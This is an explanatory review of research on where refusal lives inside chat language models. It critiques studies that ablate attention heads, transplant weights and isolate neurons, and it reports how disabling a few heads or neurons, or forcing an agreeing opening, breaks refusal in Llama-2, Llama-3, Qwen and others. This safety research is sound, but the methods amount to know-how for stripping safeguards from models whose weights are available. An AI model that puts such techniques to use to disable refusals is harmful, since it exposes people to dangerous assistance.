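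Zhou and colleagues describe a large angle as a change in the "rejection representation". The calculation doesn't fully support that description, because it involves neither refusals nor harmless requests for comparison. A head that affects how the model processes text of any kind could score highly. However, ablating the heads selected this way does raise the attack success rate, which supports the measure. On 21 November 2024, Kojima recorded the paper's ICLR review scores as 8, 8, 6 and 6, all on the accepting side of the conference's scale.

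### Searching for groups

Heads may also work together, so Zhou and colleagues built groups of heads with a greedy search called Sahara. The search starts with an empty group. In each round, it ablates each remaining head together with the current group, computes the dataset-level score, and adds the head that gives the highest score. They generally stopped at five heads.

Finding a group of three this way takes 1,024 + 1,023 + 1,022 = 3,069 evaluations, while checking every possible trio would take about 178 million. However, the search may miss the best group, and in another set of slides Zhou and colleagues concede that they cannot solve for the optimal combination. The search is weakest when two heads can substitute for each other, because neither scores well in the first round and the search may never put them together.

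They also ablated each of the 1,024 heads individually with uniform attention and measured attack success. Only a few heads made a noticeable difference, and the same ones stood out on JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. This is one of the stronger parts of the evidence, because if disrupting any head were enough to break refusal, most of the 1,024 ablations would have noticeably raised attack success.

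### Uniform attention and zeroing give different answers

The next table gives the increase in attack success rate after ablating between one and five heads that the dataset-level search selected.

| Model | Ablation | Requests | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Uniform attention | MaliciousInstruct | +0.63 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +0.70 | +0.66 |
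| Llama-2-7b-chat | Uniform attention | JailbreakBench | +0.58 | +0.65 | +0.68 | +0.62 | +0.63 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Zeroing | MaliciousInstruct | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Zeroing | JailbreakBench | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Uniform attention | MaliciousInstruct | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Uniform attention | JailbreakBench | +0.24 | +0.29 | +0.41 | +0.35 | +0.36 |
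| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Zeroing | MaliciousInstruct | +0.11 | +0.16 | +0.10 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Zeroing | JailbreakBench | +0.16 | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

In Llama-2, ablating one head chosen for a whole dataset reduces refusals nearly as much as ablating a head chosen separately for each request. This matters more for security than the headline figure of 0.64, because anyone with the weights could ablate that head permanently instead of searching for a new one for each request.

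The effect peaks at three heads. Zhou and colleagues report that ablating larger groups made the model produce nonsense, which their judge counts as a failed attack. The paper's introduction and its comparison with earlier methods both give an attack success rate of 0.72 for a single head. In the detailed results, however, 0.72 is the increase in that rate from ablating three heads on MaliciousInstruct, and no single head increases it by more than 0.63. The 0.72 figure therefore looks more like a result for three heads, which would still be a very small part of the model.

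Zeroing has almost no effect on Llama-2 in these results. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the heads matter for refusal because they extract crucial information from the prompt, and that an even average over the tokens does not capture what is malicious in it. The data also fit an explanation less favorable to their conclusion, that the uniform average gives later layers misleading input when they could have compensated for the head's absence.

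Zhou and colleagues scored the heads separately for the two ablations, and the top ten heads for uniform attention hardly overlap with the top ten for zeroing. The rows of the table may therefore compare different heads as well as different ways of disabling them. The heads that zeroing picked out also varied more between datasets, as one would expect if zeroing left little real signal for ranking heads.

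Zeroing had more effect when Zhou and colleagues chose heads separately for each request. Zeroing one head added only 0.07 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.03 on JailbreakBench, but zeroing three added 0.32 and 0.41. Llama-2's refusals therefore persisted after zeroing the groups that the dataset-level search found, but not after zeroing every group. In the same test, the effect of uniform attention did not rise steadily with the number of heads. On MaliciousInstruct, the top head for each request added 0.66, the top two only 0.28 and the top five 0.56. Zhou and colleagues suggest that parts of the model tied to the prompt format may explain a similar irregularity elsewhere in their results. Broken output is another possible explanation, as it is for the larger groups.

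The sharp difference between uniform attention and zeroing in Llama-2-7b-chat did not hold consistently in Vicuna. On JailbreakBench, uniform attention clearly did more than zeroing, with an average increase of 0.33 against 0.08 over the five group sizes. On MaliciousInstruct, zeroing did slightly more, with 0.13 against 0.11. Vicuna also refused less to begin with, so there was less refusal to remove, but that can't explain why zeroing worked about as well as uniform attention on MaliciousInstruct.

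### The prompt format and the judge

The intact model's 4% and the ablated model's 64% both come from an unusual prompt. Llama-2-7b-chat learned to refuse in a particular template, with markers around the user's turn and room for a system prompt. Zhou and colleagues left all of this out. They gave the model either the bare request or the request between the labels "Query" and "Answer", and they used the labelled format for both figures.

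They did this because a shared format makes two models comparable, and because they wanted to find parameters responsible for the model's own refusals, without help from instructions in the prompt. To show how much a prompt can help, they gave safety instructions and a few sample exchanges to two base models that had not gone through safety fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate was close to zero on all the datasets, apart from 0.05 for Llama-3-8B on JailbreakBench.

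This is a fair argument for leaving out the system prompt, but a weaker one for leaving out the template, because the model learned to refuse with the template in place. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-3 refused far fewer harmful requests without its template tokens, which suggests that the choice of format can matter.

An appendix to the paper reports a test with the official template and the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". In this test, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests in any of the three datasets. Making the safety head's attention uniform raised attack success to a little over 0.3. The head therefore still matters under realistic conditions, but the model refuses or fails to answer most of the requests even with this change. Arditi and colleagues similarly found that a longer system prompt greatly reduced attack success in the same model after they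 had deleted the refusal direction.

Zhou and colleagues also tried an elaborate system prompt that told the model to stay harmless. The ablated model sometimes repeated part of that prompt instead of refusing or answering, which they describe as a crash under conflicting instructions.

All these tests used a hand-extended list of about 40 keyword phrases to identify refusals, along with filters for short and repetitive text. An attack success rate of 0.64 therefore means that 64% of replies contained none of the phrases and passed the filters. Extending the list can only have lowered the rate, since it caused more replies to count as refusals. But nobody scored the remaining replies for dangerous content. The difference between uniform attention and zeroing is too large for a few misjudged replies to explain, but the exact rates are less reliable, especially where output had begun to break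 down.

### Later in the reply, and on other tasks

The single-request score measures only the effect on the next token, but the head also affects later parts of the reply. Chat models sometimes begin to answer a harmful request and then switch to refusing, often with a word like "however". Zhou and colleagues call this course correction. To test it in Llama-2-7b-chat, they forced the reply to open with agreement, a simple and well-known jailbreak, and compared the model with and without the safety head.

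| Requests | Forced opening, intact model | Forced opening, zeroing | Forced opening, uniform attention | Uniform attention alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

On AdvBench, the intact model still avoided a harmful answer in 65% of cases when its reply was forced to open with apparent agreement to help. Making attention uniform in one head lowered the share to 32%. The forced opening was the same in both conditions, so the difference must have arisen later in the reply. Again, zeroing the head had little effect.

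Zhou and colleagues tested whether ablating the safety head also harmed other abilities, using standard zero-shot tasks, in which a model answers questions without first seeing worked examples. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, and answering school science questions. Scores fell only slightly. They were typically higher after uniform-attention ablation than after SparseGPT or Wanda, two methods that prune a model to make it smaller. Scores after zeroing were closer to those of the pruned models. Replacing the safety head with the mean of all heads led to a similar conclusion.

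Zhou and colleagues infer that the head is "primarily responsible for safety". The tests show that the ablation didn't disable Llama-2 altogether, which is an advantage over Wei and colleagues' most destructive cuts. But in tasks of this kind a model picks from a few fixed options, and it can do that well even as its longer replies deteriorate, as they did when the groups grew. A better test of whether the head is specific to safety would compare the quality of free-form answers to harmless requests before and after the ablation.

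### Whether the heads come from pre-training

Zhou and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that attention's contribution to safety comes mainly from pre-training, before anyone teaches the model to refuse. The claim rests on two findings.

Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5 have the same pre-trained base but different fine-tuning. Their ten highest-scoring heads overlap considerably under either ablation method. There would be little reason to expect this overlap if fine-tuning had created the safety heads from scratch.

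Zhou and colleagues also replaced all the aligned model's attention parameters with those of the base model, undoing everything fine-tuning had done to the attention weights, and left the other parameters unchanged. The hybrid refused nearly as well as the original, although disrupting one head had greatly weakened refusal.

Together, these findings make it likely that fine-tuning Llama-2 did not need to build new attention patterns for refusal. They are weaker evidence that the heads had a safety function before fine-tuning. Pre-training could produce a head that picks out the most informative words in a request for purposes unrelated to refusal, and fine-tuning could then change the feed-forward networks so that its output leads to an apology. Restoring the base attention weights would still do little harm in that case, and ablating the head would still do a lot.

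The overlap has a similar weakness, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only modestly and two models with a common base may share their most influential heads for almost any task. Comparing these heads with those ranked on harmless requests would show whether the overlap is specific to safety. Although the two models share many top heads, ablating them had much less effect on Vicuna. The common base may explain which heads are available for refusal, but fine-tuning seems to determine how much refusal depends on them.

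Newer experiments on other models test the claim more directly. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, moved weights in the opposite direction, from safety-trained models into matching models without safety training. They tested two pairs, one of reasoning models built on Qwen2 and one based on Llama-3.1-8B, on prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. They read every reply themselves instead of relying on a keyword list.

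Aligned attention weights restored little refusal. In the largest test, with 100 harmful requests to the Qwen2-based pair, the hybrid with aligned attention weights refused 8 and the hybrid with aligned feed-forward weights refused 61. On three smaller sets of 30 requests for each pair, the feed-forward hybrid always refused at least 2.7 times as many requests as the attention hybrid. In the Qwen2-based pair, it also refused more harmless requests, 33 of 100 compared with 2 for the attention hybrid.

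This supports the view that safety fine-tuning acts mostly outside attention. But the 61 refusals count against Zhou and colleagues' stronger conclusion. A model with aligned feed-forward weights and untrained attention matches their transplant except in smaller components such as the embeddings. In Llama-2, such a model refused nearly as well as the fully aligned one. In the Qwen2-based pair it lost 39 of 100 refusals, and in the Llama-3.1 pair it kept between 4 and 21 out of 30, depending on the dataset. At least 31 of the 100 requests drew a refusal from neither hybrid, so refusing some of them must have required changes to both attention and the feed-forward networks, unless the smaller components made the difference.

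The two results don't flatly contradict each other. Zong and colleagues kept only requests on which the models with and without safety training disagreed, which removes the easy cases and makes any loss look larger. Their Qwen2-based model without safety training had already been fine-tuned for reasoning, so the comparison isolates the effect of safety training and provides little evidence about pre-training. Still, Zhou and colleagues' finding that refusal survived their transplant almost perfectly can't be assumed to hold for chat models in general.

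Some ability to refuse exists before safety training. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, found that the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused 48%, 35% and 16% of a set of harmful requests. They then looked for a small set of feed-forward neurons in each model that could produce refusals without the other feed-forward neurons. Their method gives every feed-forward neuron a switch and trains the switches so that the selected neurons reproduce refusals while the remaining ones produce harmful answers.

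In each case, less than 1% of the model was enough to produce refusals. With only the selected neurons active in the feed-forward networks, the models refused every harmful request in the test. A fragment that refused every request, harmful or not, would get the same score, so the ablation is better evidence. Zeroing the selected neurons raised attack success on HarmBench from 33–48% to 88–91%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

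Yu and colleagues searched only the feed-forward networks, so their result confirms that refusal can precede safety training but does not show that it resides in attention heads. Separate searches on the same model produced sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26% on average, yet each set could sustain refusal. A component can therefore pass an ablation test even if other components could also produce refusal, and the same caution applies to a head that two related models share.

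For Llama-2, the most direct test of the pre-training claim would be to ablate the safety head in the transplanted model, where the head has the base model's weights. If refusal collapsed there too, the pre-trained head would have the role in refusal that Zhou and colleagues attribute to it. If the model still refused, it would be doing so through some other mechanism, and its refusals would be little evidence about where the safety head came from.

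## Dozens of heads in four chat models

Zhou and colleagues greatly weakened refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat by making one head's attention uniform, but zeroing the small groups of heads that their dataset-level search selected had almost no effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) zeroed up to 200 heads at a time in each of four chat models, starting with those that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction.

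The models gave more harmful answers as they lost heads. In the examples that Huang and colleagues print, the models had lost 20 to 50 heads, a small share of the total, when they answered a request they had previously refused. The experiment has no comparison with randomly chosen heads, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from general damage. Ju and Shimada (2026) later made this comparison in a smaller model in *DPO-AHR*. The choice of heads clearly mattered when they masked 25, and less clearly when they masked 50.

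### Scoring heads along the refusal direction

Huang and colleagues computed a refusal direction $r$ for each model with code that Arditi and colleagues had published. They then ran each harmful request $p$ through the model once, recorded what every head $h$ added to the residual stream at the last token, and scored the head by

$$s_h^{(p)} = \frac{|O_h^{(p)} \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Here $O_h^{(p)}$ is the head's output, written $o$ in the earlier formulas. Dividing by the length of $r$ leaves the amount of that output along the direction. The absolute value discards the sign, so a head that adds 0.8 along the direction and one that subtracts 0.8 get the same score.

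For each request, they ranked the heads by this score and masked the outputs of the top $n$ while the model generated its reply, which amounts to zeroing those heads. One pass through the model scores every head, whereas Zhou and colleagues' score requires a separate ablation for each one. But the new score describes only a head's output, so masking is needed to test whether refusal depends on that head.

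The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, with 1,024 heads each, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, with 784. Huang and colleagues gave each model 50 requests from AdvBench, always took the most probable next token, and allowed replies of up to 512 tokens. They classified replies as harmful or not with Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B, a method that suits damaged models better than a keyword list does. Because the sample is small, each reply changes the rate of harmful replies by two percentage points, and a measured rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

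They also left out system prompts, which probably made Llama-2's refusal easier to break, as it did when Arditi and colleagues deleted the refusal direction.

### From refusals to answers to confusion

Huang and colleagues plot the share of harmful replies against the number of masked heads. They describe the rise as substantial after the loss of "even a moderate number" of heads, but give no table of rates. In their printed examples, Qwen wrote a fake news article after 20 heads were masked, and Llama-2 wrote another after 40. Qwen2 answered a question about mail fraud after 40, and Llama-3 answered one about poisoning food after 50. Each example is a single reply, so it shows only that masking this many heads was enough for that request. Masking fewer might also have been enough, and the same number might not work for most requests.

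As the Llama-3 example also shows, such a test can measure whether a model stops refusing without measuring whether it gives dangerous help. Huang and colleagues describe the ablated model's harmful responses as high-quality, but the part of the reply they print names ordinary kitchen spices and tells the reader to prepare the dish as usual.

With around 200 heads masked, the replies became very short or incoherent, and Huang and colleagues end their curves there. This is about a quarter of the heads in Qwen2 and a fifth of those in each of the other three models. Qwen2's replies deteriorated earlier. The model began opening them with "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by", followed by words from the request. No replies took this form with 50 heads masked, but 4% did with 100, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. For one request, Qwen2 refused when intact, complied with 50 and 100 heads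 masked, and asked for clarification with 150 and 200.

Huang and colleagues interpret these replies as confusion, not recovered safety. That seems right, since the requests were plain and the intact model had understood them. The replies still lower the measured rate of harm. If Llama Guard marks them all as safe, Qwen's harm rate with 200 heads masked can't exceed 54%, however little ability to refuse it has left. A keyword list would count the same replies as refusals because they begin with an apology. A drop in measured harm when many heads are masked could therefore look like refusal returning when the model is breaking down.

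It is harder to tell when the damage begins, because Huang and colleagues ran standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming on their models only with all heads active. A model with 50 masked heads can write a fluent paragraph and still have lost much of its ability to follow instructions, including the ones it learned about refusing.

### How many heads count as a few

Fifty heads are about 5% of the total in a model with 1,024 heads. In Llama-2, the 40 heads masked in the printed example contain about 84 million weights, roughly half as many as Wei and colleagues removed when they pruned scattered weights from the same model. Measured by the number of weights affected, masking dozens of heads is closer to pruning than to disrupting a single head.

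If general damage could be ruled out, a collapse in refusal after masking 5% of heads would mean that some heads contribute much more than others. If every head contributed equally, the masking would remove only 5% of the signal, and a model that refuses firmly should go on refusing. But the collapse wouldn't show whether one head contributed most of the signal or fifty contributed similar amounts, which matters for anyone trying to protect the model. Refusal rates for the first ten heads, one at a time, would help distinguish these possibilities.

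Fewer heads may well be enough if they are ranked by their effect on the model rather than by their outputs. Zhou and colleagues chose heads for each request by the effect of zeroing them, and removing only three made Llama-2 refuse much less often. Their judge and prompt format differed from Huang and colleagues', so the rates aren't comparable.

Another problem is that Huang and colleagues rank the heads separately for each request, so the 50 masked for one may differ from the 50 masked for another. If two requests shared only half of their heads, the experiment would involve 75. In Llama-2, some heads ranked in the top 50 for all the requests, but Huang and colleagues don't report what happens when they mask one fixed set for every request. They would need that test to support their claim that safety depends on a limited subset of heads.

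Repeating the ranking makes little difference to an attacker who has the weights, because it costs one extra pass per request. Huang and colleagues rely on it for another purpose. They argue in an appendix that the prompts used to compute the refusal direction may overlap with the test prompts, because the method finds heads separately for each request and is only a shortcut for trying every combination. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find some set of heads that breaks refusal on a given request. It is no evidence that heads found on some requests matter for others. (The overlap itself is probably a minor problem, since the direction is an average over many prompts.)

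### Heads that write against refusal

A more serious problem is that the score uses an absolute value, so a head that writes strongly against the refusal direction ranks as high as one that writes strongly along it. Masking a head that writes against the direction should make the model more likely to refuse.

Suppose four heads contribute +0.8, −0.6, +0.5 and +0.3 along the direction, and the model refuses whenever the total is positive. The intact total is 1.0. Ranking by absolute value removes the heads in the order given:

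| Heads masked | Total, ranked by absolute value | Total, ranked with the sign kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When heads are ranked with the sign kept, masking two of them stops the refusal. When they are ranked by absolute value, all four must be masked, and masking the second undoes most of the effect of masking the first. If a real model has heads like that second one near the top of the ranking, Huang and colleagues' curves overstate how many heads an attacker would need to mask. The objection therefore weakens the case for their choice of heads more than the case for their conclusion that refusal is fragile.

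*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports heads that contribute negatively to refusal in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Huang and colleagues report only the unsigned scores, so the number of such heads they masked in their four chat models is unknown.

Keeping the sign would not be enough, because zero is not a natural dividing line between refusing and complying. A head might write −0.2 along the direction on harmful requests and −0.6 on harmless ones. Both values are negative, but the 0.4 difference still helps distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Another head might write +0.7 on every prompt and get a high score without carrying any information about harm.

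Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, use a score that avoids both problems. They pair each prompt that a model refuses with a control on the same topic and in similar words that it answers. A head's score is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(o(x_i^{\text{refused}}) - o(x_i^{\text{control}})\right)\cdot \hat d$$

where $\hat d$ is the direction under study, scaled to length one. The subtraction removes whatever the head writes on both prompts, and the sign stays. In versions of Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 that Son and colleagues had fine-tuned to refuse, most heads scored close to zero. Ablating the five that contributed most to a direction shared by safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge weakened that direction more than ablating random heads did. This supports the idea that a minority of heads writes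 much of the refusal signal. But Son and colleagues measured the effect of these ablations on the internal signal and not on the models' replies, so they did not test whether five heads are enough to stop a refusal.

Huang and colleagues' score also favours heads that write long vectors. A head whose output has length 1 and lies exactly along the refusal direction scores 1. A head whose output has length 12 and lies at 85 degrees to that direction scores 1.05, although nearly everything it writes concerns something else. If the ranking picks up such heads, masking them removes that other output too and could damage a model's general abilities along with its refusals.

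The score may affect where the important heads appear to be. Huang and colleagues found them mostly in the middle and later layers, and note that Zhou and colleagues found them mainly in early ones. The refusal direction comes from a single layer, so heads after that layer can't have contributed to the signal there. But they can still write along the direction, and Huang and colleagues' score ranks them on the same scale as earlier heads. Early heads that help to recognise harm without writing along the direction would get low scores. The two studies' results could therefore differ because the studies measured different parts of the same process.

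### Masking random heads

Huang and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen heads in the main text or appendices of their paper. The closest comparison is with models they retrained to spread refusal over more heads, in which harmful replies increased more slowly. Those models were trained with half their heads switched off at random, so they might withstand the loss of any heads, whether or not the heads had a special role in refusal.

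Ablating randomly chosen components as a control separates the role of particular components from general damage to the model. Yu and colleagues ran this control for their feed-forward neurons, and the random set had a much smaller effect, which ties the loss of refusal to the neurons they selected. Huang and colleagues' curves have no random baseline.

Ju and Shimada's control is closer to the original experiment. Their paper is mainly about a training method that reduces needless refusals, but in an appendix they check Huang and colleagues' ranking on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller chat model with 672 heads. They found the top 50 heads for each of 50 harmful requests, counted how often each head appeared, and masked the same set of most frequent heads for all requests. The next table shows the percentage of harmful replies, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, after masking these heads and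 after masking the same number of random heads.

| Heads masked | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequently selected heads | 4 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 31 | 10 |
| Random heads | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 21 | 0 |

Masking five or ten heads has no clear effect. At 25 heads, the difference between selected and random heads is too large to attribute to general damage, which shows that masking a fixed set can weaken refusal without a new ranking for each request. At 50, masking random heads produces two thirds as many harmful replies as masking the selected ones, and the ten-point gap could be due to chance if the test used about 100 requests. Fifty heads make up 7.4% of this model but only 4.9% of Llama-3-8B, so Huang and colleagues' example is equivalent to masking about 33 heads here. That falls between 25 heads, where the ranking clearly mattered, and 50, where random masking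 also weakened refusal.

Both rates fell at 100 heads, probably because the model was failing. Ju and Shimada measured its perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well. Perplexity was about 12 in the intact model, 27 with the 100 selected heads masked, and 312 with 100 random heads masked. They could not tell whether the heads ranked 51st to 100th had any special connection to refusal.

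Random heads also seem to be an imperfect control. Judging by perplexity, masking them harmed the model's general ability much more than masking the selected heads did, perhaps because a random draw includes early heads on which every later layer depends. Ju and Shimada also drew only one random sequence of heads, and their paper did not go through peer review. Son and colleagues compared their five shared heads with 20 random draws, which shows much better how far the results vary by chance. A stronger test of Huang and colleagues' ranking would also use many draws, take the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, and compare the harmful replies at equal levels of general damage.

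## Twenty heads zeroed with refusal intact

Huang and colleagues got Llama-3-8B to answer a harmful request by zeroing 50 of its heads. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) used a different method to choose 20 heads to zero in the same model. It still refused 48 of the 49 requests it had refused before. Two other models kept refusing equally well.

Srivastava and Panda's experiment shows that three models can still refuse without the heads that attend most to the system prompt. They conclude that refusal is not a removable part located in these heads, and that the rest of the network compensates for losing them. But they did not measure any compensation, and a simpler explanation is that those heads may have contributed little to refusal in the first place.

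### Zeroing the heads that attend to the system prompt

The three models were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 1,024 heads each, and Gemma-2-9B-it, with 672. All date from 2023 or 2024. Srivastava and Panda reasoned that a model has to attend to the safety instructions in its system prompt in order to follow them. They therefore ranked heads by the share of attention each one gives to the system prompt while the model writes its reply:

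$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O}\,\sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}$$

Here $O$ is the set of positions in the reply, $S$ the set of positions in the system prompt, and $a_{ij}$ the head's attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. A head that attended only to the system prompt would score 1. Srivastava and Panda averaged this "Safety Attention Score" over 200 requests from HarmBench. The top head scored 0.59 in Llama-3, 0.74 in Mistral and 0.79 in Gemma.

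They then zeroed the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 heads, gave each model 50 HarmBench requests, and used a keyword list to detect refusals. A flip is a request that the intact model refused and the ablated model did not.

| Model | Requests refused when intact | Flips after zeroing 20 heads | Flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39 | 1 | 2.6% | 0.06% to 13.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.05% to 10.9% |
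| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 0 | 0.0% | 0% to 7.1% |

The last column gives exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, which suit small counts. For Gemma, the upper end is the flip rate $p$ at which 50 requests would produce no flips only 2.5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.071$$

The data are therefore consistent with a true flip rate of 10% in Mistral, but not with a collapse of refusal. The larger rises in attack success that Zhou and colleagues measured in Llama-2 were 30 percentage points or more, far outside all three intervals.

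As a control, Srivastava and Panda zeroed 20 random heads from outside the top group, and no refusals flipped. One flip in 39 or 49 is statistically indistinguishable from none, so the experiment gives no evidence that the selected heads matter more than random ones. The flip counts were the same with 5 heads zeroed as with 20, but all four settings used the same requests, so they are not four independent tests. Both the ranking and the ablation used HarmBench requests, which would be a concern if the result had been positive, because any overlap would tend to make the heads look more important than they are.

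In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) zeroed each head of Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and refusal did not change. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that zeroing one head at a time has little effect, but the test did not cover zeroing several heads together. Kwon also looked for a single direction that separates requests the model refuses from closely matched ones it answers. The best direction scored 0.73, where 1 is perfect, while a classifier that used the whole activation vector scored about 0.85. In the Qwen models, the decision to refuse seems to involve several directions. SmolLM2, a small model from another family, did have a single usable direction.

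### What an attention score leaves out

Srivastava and Panda's score measures only where a head attends. It leaves out the value and output matrices, which determine what the head adds to the residual stream. A head could place three quarters of its attention on the safety instructions and copy only information about their language or punctuation.

Attention to the system prompt can also be high for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the system prompt takes up 60 of the 100 tokens that a head can attend to. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all 100 scores 0.60, slightly more than the top head in Llama-3. A head that gives 60% of its attention to the first token of any text also scores 0.60, because the system prompt comes first. Ranking the heads again with an equally long system prompt about a harmless topic such as cooking would show how much of the score depends on the safety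 instructions.

Nine of the top 20 heads in Llama-3 are in the first layer, and they account for 52% of the group's total score. First-layer heads read only token embeddings, which don't yet combine information from different words in the request. They can respond to a single alarming word, or pass on a word from the instructions, but they can't respond to the meaning of a whole sentence. They may well contribute to refusal, but a high score is weak evidence that they do.

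The experiment also lacks a baseline without the system prompt. If the heads carried the safety instructions, zeroing them would at worst leave the model as it is without those instructions, and models with safety fine-tuning refuse many harmful requests even then. Huang and colleagues used no system prompts, and their intact Llama-3 refused the request that it later answered with 50 heads masked. Zeroing could therefore have cut off the system prompt completely in Srivastava and Panda's experiment without producing more than one flip.

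They also see the paper's main attack as evidence for compensation, since redirecting attention broke refusal in two of the three models where zeroing did not. But the attack acted on more than the 20 heads, so this contrast can't show that refusal depends on those heads.

### How models make up for missing parts

Self-repair is a real phenomenon, and researchers have measured it on other tasks. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, which the softmax function turns into a probability. Because the residual stream is a sum, each component contributes its own share to the logit of a particular token. This share is the component's direct effect. If no later component reacted, ablating the component would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. The discrepancy measures self-repair:

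$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which offsets 60% of the expected drop.

*The Hydra Effect* reports that later layers partly compensated for a disrupted attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The prompts were 1,209 unfinished statements of fact, such as one to be completed with the sport a named player plays. The researchers replaced the output of one entire attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's originally preferred answer. In their examples, a later attention layer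 contributed more than before, and late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these reactions were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

One earlier explanation for why models still work with parts missing was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it.

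Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text instead of facts. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly by token. The rest of the model might make up for almost none of a head's lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another. Self-repair did not seem to occur at all for some basic heads, including those that attend to the previous token, though Rushing and Nanda call this evidence anecdotal.

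Part of the effect comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, and the smaller divisor makes the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head would leave 9.5, but if the smaller divisor increases everything else by 2%, the logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no later head or feed-forward network has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

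Rescaling is a particular concern with zeroing. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head in a small model reduced the divisor on every token they examined, while substituting the head's output from other text reduced it on 91% of tokens. They advise against zeroing for this reason.

The rest of the repair comes partly from a small number of neurons in the feed-forward networks. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though the neuron has not taken over the component's function.

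Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They studied how four chat models judge whether a statement is true or false. Two of the models were the versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B that Srivastava and Panda used. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how 81 later units responded. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. These "counterweights" were already active in the intact model, so ablation did not switch on a hidden backup. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments.

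Their idea of a dose also helps to explain why zeroing is hard to interpret. They describe an ablation by where it puts a component's output between its values on two contrasting prompts. Applied to refusal, with $a_{\text{harmful}}$ and $a_{\text{harmless}}$ for what a head writes towards refusal on a harmful request and on a matching harmless one, the dose of a replacement value $v$ is

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{(a_{\text{harmful}} - a_{\text{harmless}})/2}, \qquad m = \frac{a_{\text{harmful}} + a_{\text{harmless}}}{2}$$

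A dose of +1 is the head's normal output on the harmful request, −1 is its output on the harmless one, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither. Zeroing sets $v$ to 0, but the resulting dose is different for every head, as three invented cases show:

| Output on harmful request | Output on harmless request | Dose when the head is zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −6 |
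| −0.2 | −0.6 | +2 |

In the first case, zeroing moves the head more than halfway from neutral to the harmless signal. In the second, it goes far past the harmless value. In the third, it makes the request look more harmful than before. Zeroing 20 heads at once could combine all three cases, and their effects might partly cancel, which could produce a null result without any self-repair. Nobody has checked whether this happened in Srivastava and Panda's models.

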